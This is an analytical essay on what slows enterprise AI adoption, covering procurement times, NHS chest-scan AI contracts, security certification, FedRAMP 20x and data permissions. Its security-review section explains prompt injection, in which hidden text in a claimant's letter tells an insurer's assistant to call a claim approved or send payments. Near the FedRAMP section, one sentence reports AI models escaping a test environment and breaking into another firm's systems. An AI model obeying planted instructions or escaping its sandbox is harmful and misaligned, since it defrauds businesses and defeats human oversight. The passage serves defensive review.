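This is nearly the reverse of Patel's experience with his podcast, where he had almost no approval steps and the models still fell short. Amodei's large customers are offered the same product as the start-ups but begin using it months later, so the product's capability can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may arise because a food company has less software to write than a software start-up and less reason to hurry. Amodei gave no figures for how long each step takes.

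He also said that many large firms find Claude Code so productive that they take shortcuts in their usual procurement process, and move much faster than when Anthropic sold them only its API, which lets a customer's own programs send requests to a model. If so, the time a purchase takes depends partly on how much the customer wants the product.

It is less clear that better models caused the shortcuts. Claude Code is ready to use, whereas a firm that buys API access still has to build something with it, so the finished product may have attracted these firms. Many of them already used the API, and their lawyers and security staff had probably dealt with Anthropic before. Amodei spoke only of procurement, not of shorter security reviews or earlier access to data.

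Amodei sells AI, so he benefits when potential customers hear that banks and drug companies are rushing to buy it. He also benefits from blaming customers' procedures when sales fall short of what his forecasts for the technology would imply. Patel pressed him on that mismatch. Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI as able as Nobel laureates, was probably one to three years away, yet Anthropic was spending somewhat less on computing power than some of its rivals.

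Amodei answered that he was less sure about adoption than about the technology. He said trillions in revenue might follow the geniuses within a year or two, or perhaps as long as five. A company that bought computing power expecting tenfold growth, he added, could go bankrupt if the growth came a year late. Anthropic's spending suggests that he believes what he says about delay, but he may still be wrong about how long it will last.

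By the end of the exchange, the two men disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepted that institutions might cause "a slight slowdown". He objected to people who say that AI is basically at AGI already and that only slow adoption hides it, and Amodei said he did not believe that either. Amodei also said that models' inability to use a computer screen reliably was blocking deployment. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, he said models' scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

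### Where the three views part

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions set the pace of AI adoption. Their view differs from Patel's and Amodei's on four points relevant to approval. None of them has timed the approval steps separately, so some entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| | Institutions set the pace (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Missing capability (Patel) | Fast but not instant (Amodei) |
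|---|---|---|---|
| How long do the steps take? | Long where mistakes are dangerous, because safety testing is slow | For an AI that could do a whole job, less time and trouble than hiring a person | Long enough to put large firms many months behind start-ups |
| What share of the delay do they explain? | A small share for purchasing and more for safety, with most of the delay due to reorganising work | A small share, with most of the delay due to what models can't do | A real share, alongside persuading managers and changing how people work |
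| Can organisations skip them? | Sometimes, but at a high risk where errors harm people | Firms would find a way if the AI were good enough | In part, as some firms already do with purchasing |
| Do they yield to better AI? | Mostly not, because the limits lie outside the technology | Almost entirely, once AI learns on the job | In part, but no product is attractive enough to remove them |

Patel and the defenders of slow institutions both put little of the blame for slow AI adoption on purchasing paperwork, though for opposite reasons. If the paperwork turned out to take two years at a typical large company, both would have to explain why such a long wait mattered so little.

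Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Patel most about what happens after a company approves a product. They expect years of reorganisation, while Patel would expect the company to need little time if its assistant could learn like a new employee, and to get limited value from it otherwise.

One way to separate the views is to imagine that AI stopped improving. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had suggested on Patel's podcast that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even then. Patel disagreed, and guessed in June 2025 that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. If AI use kept climbing for years after progress stopped, institutions must have caused much of the earlier delay, whereas if it soon levelled off, the cause was the models' limited capability.

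Patel's own guess implies that institutions account for more of the delay than his talk of "cope" suggests. If the models of mid-2025 could have replaced even a tenth of white-collar jobs, firms still had much adopting to do. Nobody can test this fully while the models keep improving, but a company that bought an older and a newer model from the same supplier, under the same rules, would provide a small test.

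## How long buying and contracting take

Published averages for the time it takes to buy business software range from under two months to nearly a year. Buyers all go through much the same stages. They write a specification, invite bids or draw up a shortlist, evaluate the candidates, negotiate with the one they prefer, secure funding and sign.

A purchase can stall at any of these stages. Levelpath, which sells purchasing software, surveyed corporate software buyers in June 2026 and asked what had most often delayed or derailed their purchases over the past year. *How Long Should an Enterprise Software Purchase Take?* (Rose, 2026) reports that 58% named security review, 57% vendor evaluation, 56% changing needs that forced them to redefine the purchase, 54% contract review, 52% contract negotiations and 52% internal disagreement. These figures are close, so no one stage looks like the main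 cause of delay.

Buyers have to revise the specification when their needs change. The insurer might ask for an assistant that summarises claims, then learn from a bidder's demonstration that the product can also draft letters. If it adds letters to the specification, it has to compare the bids again. Finance departments also have reason to hesitate, because many AI products charge by use. 01net's *AI Tops Enterprise Buying Priorities Yet Takes the Longest to Buy* reports that 35% of respondents in the same survey said their AI bills had been higher than they had budgeted.

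### Minimum periods in public tenders

Public bodies often have to give bidders a minimum amount of time, while private firms can set whatever deadline they like. Under the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, a public body that holds an open tender for a large contract must normally allow at least 35 days for bids, or 30 if suppliers can bid electronically. After choosing a winner, it must wait at least ten days before signing so that the losing bidders have time to object.

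The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, which covers most public buyers outside Scotland, requires buyers to allow at least 25 days for bids if suppliers bid electronically and all the documents are published at the start. After the award, the buyer must wait eight working days before signing the contract. In urgent cases, or when the buyer has given proper advance notice, the minimum for bids falls to 15 days in the EU and 10 in the UK. A two-stage tender, in which suppliers first apply to take part, adds roughly a month. Buyers who choose from a list of pre-approved suppliers may face shorter minimums or none.

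Fixed periods of this kind add up to only about five or six weeks in an ordinary electronic tender, so they can't explain why a purchase takes a year.

### Contract terms specific to AI

Most business software comes with a master service agreement, a contract between buyer and supplier that covers terms such as service levels and privacy. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, writes that lawyers know the usual clauses well but are still working through the questions AI raises. These include whether the supplier may train a model on the customer's data, who owns a model adjusted using that data, and whether material in the original training set could expose the buyer to a lawsuit.

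A flat ban on training is easy to write, and an insurer whose claims files contain medical reports would probably want one. The terms are harder to write if the insurer also wants the assistant to learn from its handlers' corrections, because the lawyers have to agree on who else may benefit from them. Ownership can be hard to agree on too, since an insurer that pays to adjust a model may want to keep it after changing supplier, but most of the adjusted model is still the supplier's property.

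Liability for errors is probably the hardest term to settle, because the loss can be far larger than the price. Software suppliers usually cap what they will pay at some multiple of the fees. Suppose the assistant costs $300,000 a year and its misreading of one exclusion leads the insurer to refuse several million dollars of valid claims. A cap at one year's fees would leave the insurer with most of the loss. But the supplier can reasonably say that it doesn't control how carefully the claims handlers check the summaries.

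Insurers may also need audit rights, which Wisconsin's insurance regulator suggests they put in their contracts. A supplier with thousands of customers won't want each of them inspecting its offices, so the two sides may settle on an outside auditor's certification.

The last difficult term covers changes of model, and it matters more when AI progresses faster. A supplier may replace the model inside its product several times during a contract, and the new one may give a different result for the same claim. The insurer would want notice and enough time to rerun its test on old claims, while the supplier would want to retire old models that cost money to keep running. A hospital such as UC Davis Health, which sends a replacement model back to its committee, needs enough notice for the committee to meet.

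Some buyers avoid part of the negotiation by signing shorter contracts. 01net reports that 36% of the buyers in Levelpath's survey had shortened their contracts and 39% had added clauses that let them take their data elsewhere. Only 16% had pushed for a cap on costs. A shorter contract makes each clause matter less, but the parties have to negotiate again sooner.

Tunguz expects these difficulties to ease with practice. He gives no durations, though, so we can't tell from his account how many weeks each disputed clause adds.

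### Chest scans in 66 NHS trusts

The most detailed account of an AI purchase comes from the National Health Service (NHS) in England. In mid-2023 NHS England, the service's national body, set aside £21 million to bring AI tools for reading chest scans to 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, which run its general hospitals. The tools flag scans that may show lung cancer or other problems, and most also move urgent cases up the queue, but people still make every decision.

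Twelve regional imaging networks handled the buying for their trusts. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of them between March and September 2024. The researchers interviewed staff and suppliers 51 times, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. They studied three of the networks in depth, along with two trusts in each. One of the two networks that did not take part was having serious difficulties with the project, so the study may miss some of the worst delays.

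NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools in December. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) gives the actual dates for the three networks, here called A, B and C.

| Network | Contract signed | Months late | First clinical use | Months late | Months from contract to use |
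|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | 4 | September 2024 | 9 | 6 |
| B | May 2024 | 6 | July 2024 | 7 | 2 |
| C | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 13 | 4 |

Of the programme's 66 trusts, 24 were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

Network A overran its plan by 9 months, B by 7 and C by 13. Their contracts were signed 4, 6 and 10 months late, which together equals 20 of the 29 months, or about two-thirds. The rest built up after signing, in a stage planned for one month that took between two and six. Signing earlier didn't guarantee earlier use, as network A signed two months before B but started two months after it.

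These fractions are shares of the overrun against NHS England's plan, not of the whole adoption lag, which also includes the months the plan set aside for buying and any time the tools were on the market before the programme began. The fractions also depend on how realistic the plan was. If it had allowed four months between contract and use, network C's hospitals would have been due to start in March 2024. They would then have been ten months late, and the delay in contracting would match the whole overrun.

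#### What held up the contracts

Losing suppliers caused much of the delay. Sixteen companies bid across the ten networks, with four to nine bids per network, and only two companies won contracts. Every network then heard from disappointed bidders, some of whom only wanted feedback, while others disputed the decision, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. One consultant radiologist told Ramsay and colleagues that the initial procurement was quick and "the lengthiest bit's been all the contesting legal challenges". This is mostly decision time, since the panels had already read and scored the bids. The researchers don't say how many weeks the challenges added.

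The networks also had no authority to sign for their trusts, which are used to making their own contracts. Some networks chose a lead trust to sign a contract that the other trusts agreed to adopt, while in other networks each trust completed its own. Ramsay and colleagues found that these contracting arrangements delayed preparations by several weeks.

Choosing a product took effort too. The radiologists, IT staff and other specialists on the panels already had full workloads, and one radiologist recalled doing the work over Christmas, during a strike by junior doctors. Some panel members doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers sent large amounts of documentation, some of it very technical, but often failed to show how their tools would fit the local IT systems. A few networks coped by having each member score only the criteria they understood. Panel members thought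 a demonstration on their own systems would have helped.

A better product would not have given the networks the power to sign contracts for their trusts. One that was plainly ahead of its rivals might still have saved time by making the choice easier and leaving the losing bidders less to argue about. One radiologist thought the companies' products all gave very similar results.

#### What held up use after signature

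Each trust had its own procedures for approving patient safety and data handling. Many were unwilling or unable to accept forms that didn't follow their own template, so staff couldn't write one set of documents for a whole network. Some committees met infrequently, so finished paperwork waited for the next meeting. At one trust, the clinical safety officer instead joined an extended project meeting and went through the hazard documents there, which sped up approval.

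The hospitals' IT systems caused a further delay, unrelated to approval. Trusts stored and managed their scans on different systems, so engineers often had to connect the AI tool separately at each one. One network had already moved all its trusts to the same system. Its lead said a colleague had compared such projects to "skateboarding on gravel" usually, but on concrete in this network. Another network used the programme to standardise its systems, which delayed the AI tools but may make the next tool easier to install.

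Another network lead feared that hospitals would take so long to deploy the tool that they would waste a two-year contract. If the two years began at signing, network A would have used a quarter of that time before using the tool for its first patient.

#### The later phase

Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) describes the researchers' later study of how hospitals used the tools. Trusts had often taken radiology, data or IT staff off their normal jobs to manage the project, or asked them to do both. The inexperience of these staff delayed the start in some places. That matches the first phase, in which interviewees said that a dedicated project manager made an important difference.

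One supplier went bankrupt, and the trust that used its tool had to stop using it. Financial checks on suppliers during purchasing are meant to prevent this kind of loss.

The tools' benefits were modest. Where the researchers could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90% of the images highly suspicious for cancer, and more urgent scans were more likely to get a report within 24 hours. Overall costs were lower than before, but the gain in patients' health was negligible. The delay therefore probably did these patients little harm, although the researchers say the long-term effects remain untested.

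In June 2026, the government announced another £20 million to bring AI for chest X-rays to every English trust by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). The Independent's *£20m artificial intelligence tech ‘will speed up cancer diagnosis for millions’* (2026) reported that about half of trusts were using it. If the government meets its target, the programme will have taken about six years from launch to reach every trust.

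#### A second NHS case

At five other NHS hospitals, which were installing a tool that looks for spinal fractures in existing scans, most of the recorded wait came after the contract was signed. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* reports that the hospitals took 5 to 13 months after signing to get approval for handling patient data. Another 7 to 12 months passed before the tool analysed its first scan, and one hospital withdrew. Even the quickest hospital therefore needed at least a year after signing, compared with two to six months in the three chest networks. The share of delay due to purchasing can vary a great deal, even within one health service.

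### How long private firms take

The best figures for private firms come from Vertice, which manages software purchases for its customers and publishes average times from their transactions. These averages use recorded dates, which are more reliable than buyers' memories. But Vertice's customers may not be typical, and the company benefits if purchasing looks slow, because it advertises that it usually halves purchasing times.

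According to Vertice's *Procurement cycle time* (2026), a new purchase took 53.9 days on average in the third quarter of 2026, up from 39.3 in the second. Part of that rise may be seasonal, since times peaked at 70.6 days in August and began to fall in September. Renewals took longer, at 90.5 days, partly because buyers often repeat the security, legal and privacy reviews when a supplier has added AI features or changed its data terms. A slow renewal delays adoption much less, though, because staff normally have the product already.

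Larger contracts take longer. Vertice's *Procurement cycle time by contract value* (2026) gives 55.8 days for contracts under $10,000 and 91 days for those above $100,000. Both figures are higher than the average for new purchases, so they must include renewals.

Vertice's *Procurement process stage completion times* (2026) breaks the process into seven stages. These are its figures for the first quarter of 2026:

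| Stage | Share finished within a day | 80% finished within | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 67% | 13 days | 11.8 |
| Intake of the request | 59% | 10 days | 10.3 |
| Legal approval | 42% | 14 days | 9.6 |
| Commercial approval | 45% | 11 days | 8.3 |
| IT and security approval | 55% | 8 days | 7.1 |
| Executive approval | 64% | 4 days | 5.8 |
| Contracting | 71% | 2 days | 3.1 |

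Most purchases move quickly through most stages, and a minority with long delays raise the averages. Executives took 5.8 days on average to approve a purchase, yet they approved four in five within four days. Two-thirds of negotiations finished within a day, so the remaining third must have averaged about five weeks for the overall average to be 11.8 days. An AI contract with unfamiliar terms on training and liability seems more likely than most to face a long delay, but Vertice doesn't report AI purchases separately.

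By the third quarter, legal approval had lengthened to 11 days and negotiation to 13.1, while security and executive approval had hardly changed. These figures show no sign that lawyers are getting quicker with practice, as Tunguz expected them to, but they cover all software, not only AI. Vertice thinks reviews of AI suppliers are one likely cause of the year's slowdown. It also notes that contracts under $10,000, which rarely get a deep security or legal review, were the only group still slowing in the third quarter. That suggests a more general cause, such as tighter budgets.

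### AI compared with ordinary software

Two surveys that compare AI directly with other purchases disagree. In Levelpath's survey, AI purchases took longer. Rose reports that 72% of AI purchases above $10,000 took at least 11 weeks, against 57% of traditional software purchases. The most common answer was 16 to 20 weeks for AI and 7 to 10 for standard software. IT Brew's *Why does buying software take so long?* adds that the survey measured from the time of need to final approval, so the figures include some time before anyone contacts a supplier.

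Menlo Ventures, which invests in AI companies, surveyed more than 700 American healthcare executives for *2025: The State of AI in Healthcare* (Yap, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The survey found that hospitals and clinics bought AI faster than traditional IT, but health insurers bought it more slowly.

| Buyer | Traditional IT | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital systems | 8.0 months | 6.6 months |
| Outpatient clinics | 6.0 months | 4.7 months |
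| Health insurers | 9.4 months | 11.3 months |
| Drug and biotech companies | about 10 months | about 10 months |

Hospitals spent most of their AI money on tools that write up doctors' notes or handle coding and billing, which are fairly mature products with an obvious benefit. Buyers told Menlo that they approve a tool faster if it has no direct contact with patients. Yap and colleagues report that Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital group, put a note-writing assistant into 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices, its fastest introduction of any technology in over 20 years. Insurers were still mostly running pilots. The difference between hospitals and insurers may therefore come from what they were buying and how much they wanted it. Amodei says something similar about companies that take shortcuts to get Claude Code.

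Levelpath's comparison has a similar weakness. If firms spend more on AI than on their other software, some of the extra weeks come from the size of the contract. Larger buying groups may also add time. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* found that a typical buying group has 14 members when a product includes generative AI and seven when it doesn't. A group twice the size is harder to schedule and more likely to include someone who objects.

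Sellers report longer times than buyers. SaaStr, a site for software companies, gives an average sales cycle of 24 weeks for contracts worth more than $100,000 a year, nearly twice Vertice's 91 days (13 weeks). Sellers probably start counting at the first conversation, which can come months before the customer files a request. SaaStr also reports that the average for all deals fell from 25 weeks in the first half of 2025 to 19 weeks in the second.

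In G2's *AI Is Reshaping How B2B Software Deals Are Won and Lost*, security review was the source of delay buyers named most often, cited by 39% of them and by half of those at large enterprises. In Vertice's transaction records, however, security approval takes about a week on average, less than negotiation or legal approval. The difference may arise because Vertice times only the sign-off, while buyers also remember the weeks they spent waiting for a supplier to answer the security team's questions.

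## How long security review and certification take

A supplier has to answer questions and provide evidence before a buyer's security team can approve its product, and some of that evidence takes months to obtain.

Each buyer does its own security review, but a supplier can show the same certification to every customer. Certification can therefore take a year without delaying a buyer, provided the supplier finished it before the buyer started the purchase. It delays the buyer when the supplier is a young company, or when an established supplier has launched a product that its last audit didn't cover. Many AI products fit one of these two cases.

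### Inside the buyer's review

The insurer's security team would start by sending the supplier of the claims assistant a questionnaire about where the supplier stores data, which of its staff can read it and how soon it tells customers about a breach. Large suppliers keep standard answers ready, but a small one may have to pull an engineer off other work to write them.

The team then asks for evidence, such as an audit report, a summary of the latest penetration test and a list of subcontractors. The list matters more than usual for AI because the company selling a claims assistant often sends the text to a model that another company runs, so the insurer has to check both companies.

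If the product will handle sensitive data, an analyst may also test it, for example by logging in as a junior handler and trying to open a restricted file. The analyst rates each weakness by how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. The supplier can fix a serious weakness, or the business can ask for an exception, as GitLab's business owners do when they accept a documented deficiency. Someone with authority then signs off.

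Suppose the supplier takes two weeks to answer the questionnaire. An analyst starts reading the answers a week later and needs two days to finish. The supplier takes another week to answer her follow-up questions, and the head of security signs four days after that. The review has taken about five weeks, but the insurer's staff have worked on it for perhaps three days. If the purchasing system starts counting when the analyst finishes, it will record less than a week.

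### What AI adds to the review

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text. A claimant could therefore hide a sentence in a letter to an insurer, in white type on a white page, telling the insurer's AI assistant to describe the claim as already approved. Security specialists call this *prompt injection*. Most of the usual security questions concern who can log in, but this attacker only has to send a letter. A questionnaire can't establish whether the product resists such attacks, so the reviewer has to test it with letters written to fool it. The time this takes depends partly on the model, because one that resisted the letters might pass at the first attempt.

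Data retention depends on the supplier's policy. Suppliers may keep copies of questions and answers to investigate faults or misuse. For the insurer, this would mean that extracts from medical reports were stored in a second place and deleted on a different date. The reviewer has to find out how long the supplier keeps the copies, who can read them and whether the insurer can turn off retention. That takes minutes if the supplier's standard terms are acceptable and much longer if the lawyers have to negotiate an exception.

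The review also gets harder when the assistant can act. A hidden instruction might make an assistant that only reads claims files give a wrong summary, but if the assistant can also send emails and authorise payments, the same instruction could send money to a criminal. The security team would want to know which actions need a person's approval, and whether the logs separate the assistant's actions from the claims handler's. An insurer could get through the review sooner by buying the read-only version, although it would need another review before adding emails and payments.

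### Why some certificates take months

Many suppliers answer part of the questionnaire with a SOC 2 report, which an accountant prepares under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether its systems process data correctly.

In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the supplier's controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months.

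A supplier might have a rule that it closes an employee's account within a day of the employee leaving. For a Type I report, the auditor can read the rule and look at the system that carries it out. For a Type II report, the auditor samples people who left during the period and compares their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed. If the period runs from January to June, the auditor has to wait until June to check that month's departures. Software can collect the records automatically, and AI can help with the paperwork, but neither can remove that wait.

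Suppose a supplier with no certification needs two months to prepare, chooses a six-month observation period and then waits six weeks for the auditor's report. Faster work could shorten only the preparation and the report, which together take three and a half of the nine and a half months.

The parties have some choice about the fixed period. The supplier can choose three months for its first report, and a buyer can accept a Type I report now and make the Type II a condition of renewal. After its first report, a supplier usually runs one period after another, so later customers don't have to wait. It covers any gap since the last report with a "bridge letter", in which its own managers state that nothing important has changed.

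The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish ISO 27001, but independent certification bodies issue the certificates. The standard sets requirements for how a company identifies risks to its information, chooses controls and checks that they work. An auditor first reads the company's documents, then returns to check whether staff follow them. The standard sets no observation window like the one in a Type II report, but the company must have audited itself and reported the results to its management, so a newly written system isn't ready for certification. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

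The same two bodies published ISO 42001, a similar standard for AI, in December 2023. It requires a company that makes or uses AI systems to assign responsibility for them, assess how they might affect people and keep checking them. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. An insurer that asks for both ISO 42001 and ISO 27001 adds another audit for the supplier, though the standards share much of their structure and the supplier can often combine the audit visits.

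### FedRAMP's year and its five weeks

The US government publishes far more about its security approvals than private firms do. Its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks cloud services, meaning software that runs on the supplier's computers, before federal agencies use them. An outside assessor examines the supplier once for the whole government, as in certification, but government staff then check the assessor's work, as in a buyer's review.

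Under the older path, called Rev5, a supplier first had to find an agency willing to sponsor it. The supplier hired an assessor, the agency reviewed the evidence and approved the service, and FedRAMP did a final review. Other agencies could then reuse the evidence, though each still had to decide for itself whether to approve the service.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced in August 2025 that authorisations now took about five weeks, down from an average of over a year in mid-2024. FedRAMP (2025) had explained a few days earlier that "under five weeks" was its typical time for reviewing services an agency had already authorised, so the figure leaves out the time a supplier needs to get that agency's authorisation.

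The older figure seems to measure the same stage. FedRAMP (2025) reported that it began the financial year in October 2024 with nearly 90 services in the queue and planned to complete only 50 that year. At that rate, a service joining the back of the queue would have waited almost 22 months. By July 2025, the queue had fallen to fewer than 15 services, and FedRAMP had authorised more than 100 in six months, or about four a week. At that rate, a queue of 15 would clear in about four weeks. Both estimated waits are close to the official times, so most of the original year was probably spent in the queue.

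| Interval | Around October 2024 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's final review | Over a year, at times nearly two | Under five weeks in July, under 30 days by September |
| Supplier's whole effort, once it had a sponsor | 2 to 3 years expected | No official average |

If the final review fell from fifteen months to one and nothing else changed, a supplier expecting two to three years would still have needed ten months to almost two years. Finding a sponsor would have taken additional time. FedRAMP quoted a trade group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, which said in 2024 that the cost made it hard for many agencies to sponsor even one new service a year. Several agencies sponsored none of the services they used.

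### What 20x changed

GSA announced a replacement path, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Companies can now apply to FedRAMP directly, without a sponsor. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) presents this as a way to open the programme to AI suppliers.

20x also changed the evidence that suppliers provide. Under Rev5 they wrote long descriptions of their controls, but now they have to meet Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes that FedRAMP can measure, and automate as much of the checking as they can. A supplier that once wrote a paragraph about encrypting its files might instead run a program that inspects every storage area each day and reports any that are unencrypted. An assessor still has to confirm that the program checks the right things.

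In August 2025 FedRAMP also began prioritizing AI chat services for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a service needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers (FedRAMP, 2025). The supplier also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of joining the priority list. That condition excludes suppliers with most of the work still to do, so times measured from the listing date omit much of the preparation.

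FedRAMP gave the chosen suppliers extra help before they submitted their evidence. In December, FedRAMP (2025) said it would serve as the assessor for the first AI services, which it had never done before. It also planned for its staff to go through the evidence with individual agencies.

Most suppliers had a long wait for 20x itself. The first pilot drew 26 providers, which FedRAMP (2025) noted was more than its old authorisation board had handled in its last four years. FedRAMP limited the second pilot to ten general participants. It had hoped to open the path to everyone by March 2026 but did so in June, as it announced in *Propelling Change* (2026). A supplier that was ready in autumn 2025 but had no place in a pilot could wait or go back to looking for a sponsor.

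### OpenAI's route through the process

OpenAI was the first company on the priority list. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for organisations, was due to get authorisation at the Low level by early November 2025. The levels reflect how much damage a breach could do. Low is for information whose loss would do limited harm, and Moderate extends to sensitive but unclassified records.

| Date | Event |
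|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | The chief information officers' council asks FedRAMP to prioritise AI chat services |
| 18 August 2025 | FedRAMP's priority criteria take effect |
| 2 September 2025 | FedRAMP adds ChatGPT to the priority list |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Government shutdown |
| 9 January 2026 | Certification date on OpenAI's official listing, probably for Low |
| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI announces authorisation at Moderate |
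| November 2026 | OpenAI still holds a pilot certification, now called Class C |

FedRAMP created the priority scheme in August, and its change log shows that ChatGPT joined the list on 2 September. FedScoop (2025) also reports that OpenAI received priority in September, though accounts of this case sometimes give August.

The date of the Low authorisation is less certain. FedRAMP's listing for OpenAI describes the service as certified "as of 1/9/2026". Since OpenAI didn't announce Moderate until late April, the January date most likely marks the Low authorisation. However, Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) reported on 19 February, from an unnamed source, that the three companies were still "on the verge" of Low approval. FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, the listing for the AI search company Perplexity, gives a certification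 date of 1 February, which is also before that article. Perhaps the source's information was out of date, or perhaps FedRAMP dated the certifications from a decision that the companies only learned of some weeks later. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) gives a third date, January 2025, but this is probably a mistake for 2026, as 20x didn't exist in January 2025.

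If the listing is right, ChatGPT's FedRAMP 20x Low authorization took just over four months from the date it was prioritized, about twice as long as planned. The government shutdown, which had nothing to do with ChatGPT's capabilities, accounts for up to six weeks of the roughly two-month overrun. In *The Work Continues* (2025), FedRAMP postponed every planned phase of 20x by about three months after the government reopened.

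ChatGPT Enterprise received Moderate authorisation three and a half months after Low, and nearly eight months after FedRAMP gave it priority. OpenAI had launched the product in August 2023, 32 months before the Moderate authorisation, so only a quarter of the wait came after FedRAMP gave it priority. OpenAI may not have been seeking authorisation for some of the earlier period, and some agencies could use its models through cloud suppliers that already had approval.

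When OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate authorisation, it said that use remained subject to each agency's own policies and authorisation decisions. Agencies also get a version with fewer features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists only the ordinary chat mode for the web version of ChatGPT.

New models now reach federal customers much faster than the service did. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026 and, according to Nextgov/FCW, to federal customers a day later, because the certification covers the service rather than each model in it. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services did not get them until late July, two or more weeks later.

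In November 2026, Perplexity became the first company with a full Class C certification under the final 20x rules. According to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026), nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. OpenAI's listing showed one agency authorisation late that month, but more agencies may have used ChatGPT, as FedRAMP admits that it lacks good data on how widely agencies use the pilot products.

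### What caused the speed-up

The drop in authorisation times to five weeks, which GSA credited to 20x, was for reviews on the older Rev5 path. By the end of July 2025, only four services had been authorised through 20x, compared with more than a hundred through Rev5 in the same financial year.

A better explanation, from FedRAMP's own account, is that by December 2024, three months before the announcement of 20x, it had made the backlog its overriding priority and moved nearly all its staff onto it. The FedRAMP Board also narrowed the final review from trying to eliminate all risk to making sure that agencies had the information to judge the risk for themselves. The programme's budget was shrinking at the time, so extra money can't explain the result. The narrower review and the extra reviewers came together, so their effects can't be separated.

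Political pressure helped bring about these changes. The White House budget office had ordered an overhaul in July 2024, and the new administration asked in early 2025 for visible progress within six months. Earlier pressure had achieved less. A previous FedRAMP draft framework would have moved generative AI up the queue but created no new path to authorisation, so AI suppliers would still have had to meet all the existing requirements.

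Comparing OpenAI with the first four companies through 20x gives no sign that AI priority made the assessment itself quicker. None of the four was selling a general AI chat service. They included Flock Safety, known for its number-plate cameras, and Vanta, which sells compliance software. All four received Low pilot authorisations in July 2025, less than four months after 20x launched and within about two months of FedRAMP publishing the pilot's procedure. OpenAI took at least four months with priority, although the shutdown slowed it and its product may have been harder to assess.

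Priority status helped mainly by getting services into the pilot. The first pilot stopped taking ordinary submissions on 19 August 2025, two weeks before ChatGPT joined the priority list, but FedRAMP exempted priority services from the deadline. Without that exemption, OpenAI would have had to compete for a place in the second pilot or wait until June 2026. The focus on AI also put other suppliers at a disadvantage, since GSA acknowledged that it would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

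Better technology played a smaller part. Automated evidence probably saves time on the 20x path, but the programs that produce it inspect a supplier's settings and work equally well however good the supplier's model is. More capable AI may have mattered indirectly, by making officials want it enough to ask for an exception. Even so, the dates moved because officials changed the rules, so under the test for capability-independent lag, better models alone don't explain the change.

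Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process* describes a 2026 proposal for a temporary route to entry-level status for services that already have a completed outside assessment, such as a SOC 2 Type II report. This would spare certified suppliers some duplicate work, but a new supplier would still have to complete the observation period, with a different auditor.

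A shorter review may catch fewer problems, but the old reviews also left some questions unanswered. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft cloud service even though, after years of delay, the company had not fully explained how it protected data moving between its servers or given reviewers the documents they wanted. They also note that suppliers choose and pay the assessors who examine them.

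Under the new rules, more of the checking happens after approval. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. According to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, then said companies that can't fix dangerous weaknesses quickly should not sell to the government. Some suppliers had objected that they lacked the resources to make such repairs within days.

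## How long data access and permissions take

After an insurer signs the contract for its claims assistant and accepts the supplier's audit report, its claims handlers may still be unable to use the assistant. The assistant has to read claims files, and neither document specifies which ones it may read. Someone must first find out who is responsible for the files, whether the law allows this use of them, and which employees may see the assistant's answers.

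### From a shared drive to an access list

The insurer first has to find the data. The main record of a motor claim may be in a twenty-year-old claims system, with the photographs on a shared drive and the lawyers' letters in email. It then has to classify the data, for example by separating repair invoices from medical reports, because stricter rules apply to health records.

A *privacy impact assessment* is a written analysis of what a project will do with personal data, how that could harm people and how the organisation will reduce the risk. EU and UK law require one when the processing is likely to put people at high risk, so an assistant that reads thousands of medical reports probably needs one. The insurer also needs a legal basis, the ground on which the law permits the use. It collected the reports to settle claims, so it can fairly easily argue that summarising them for a handler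 serves the same purpose. Training a fraud model on them would be harder to justify. If the insurer can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection regulator, which has up to eight weeks to reply and can take six more.

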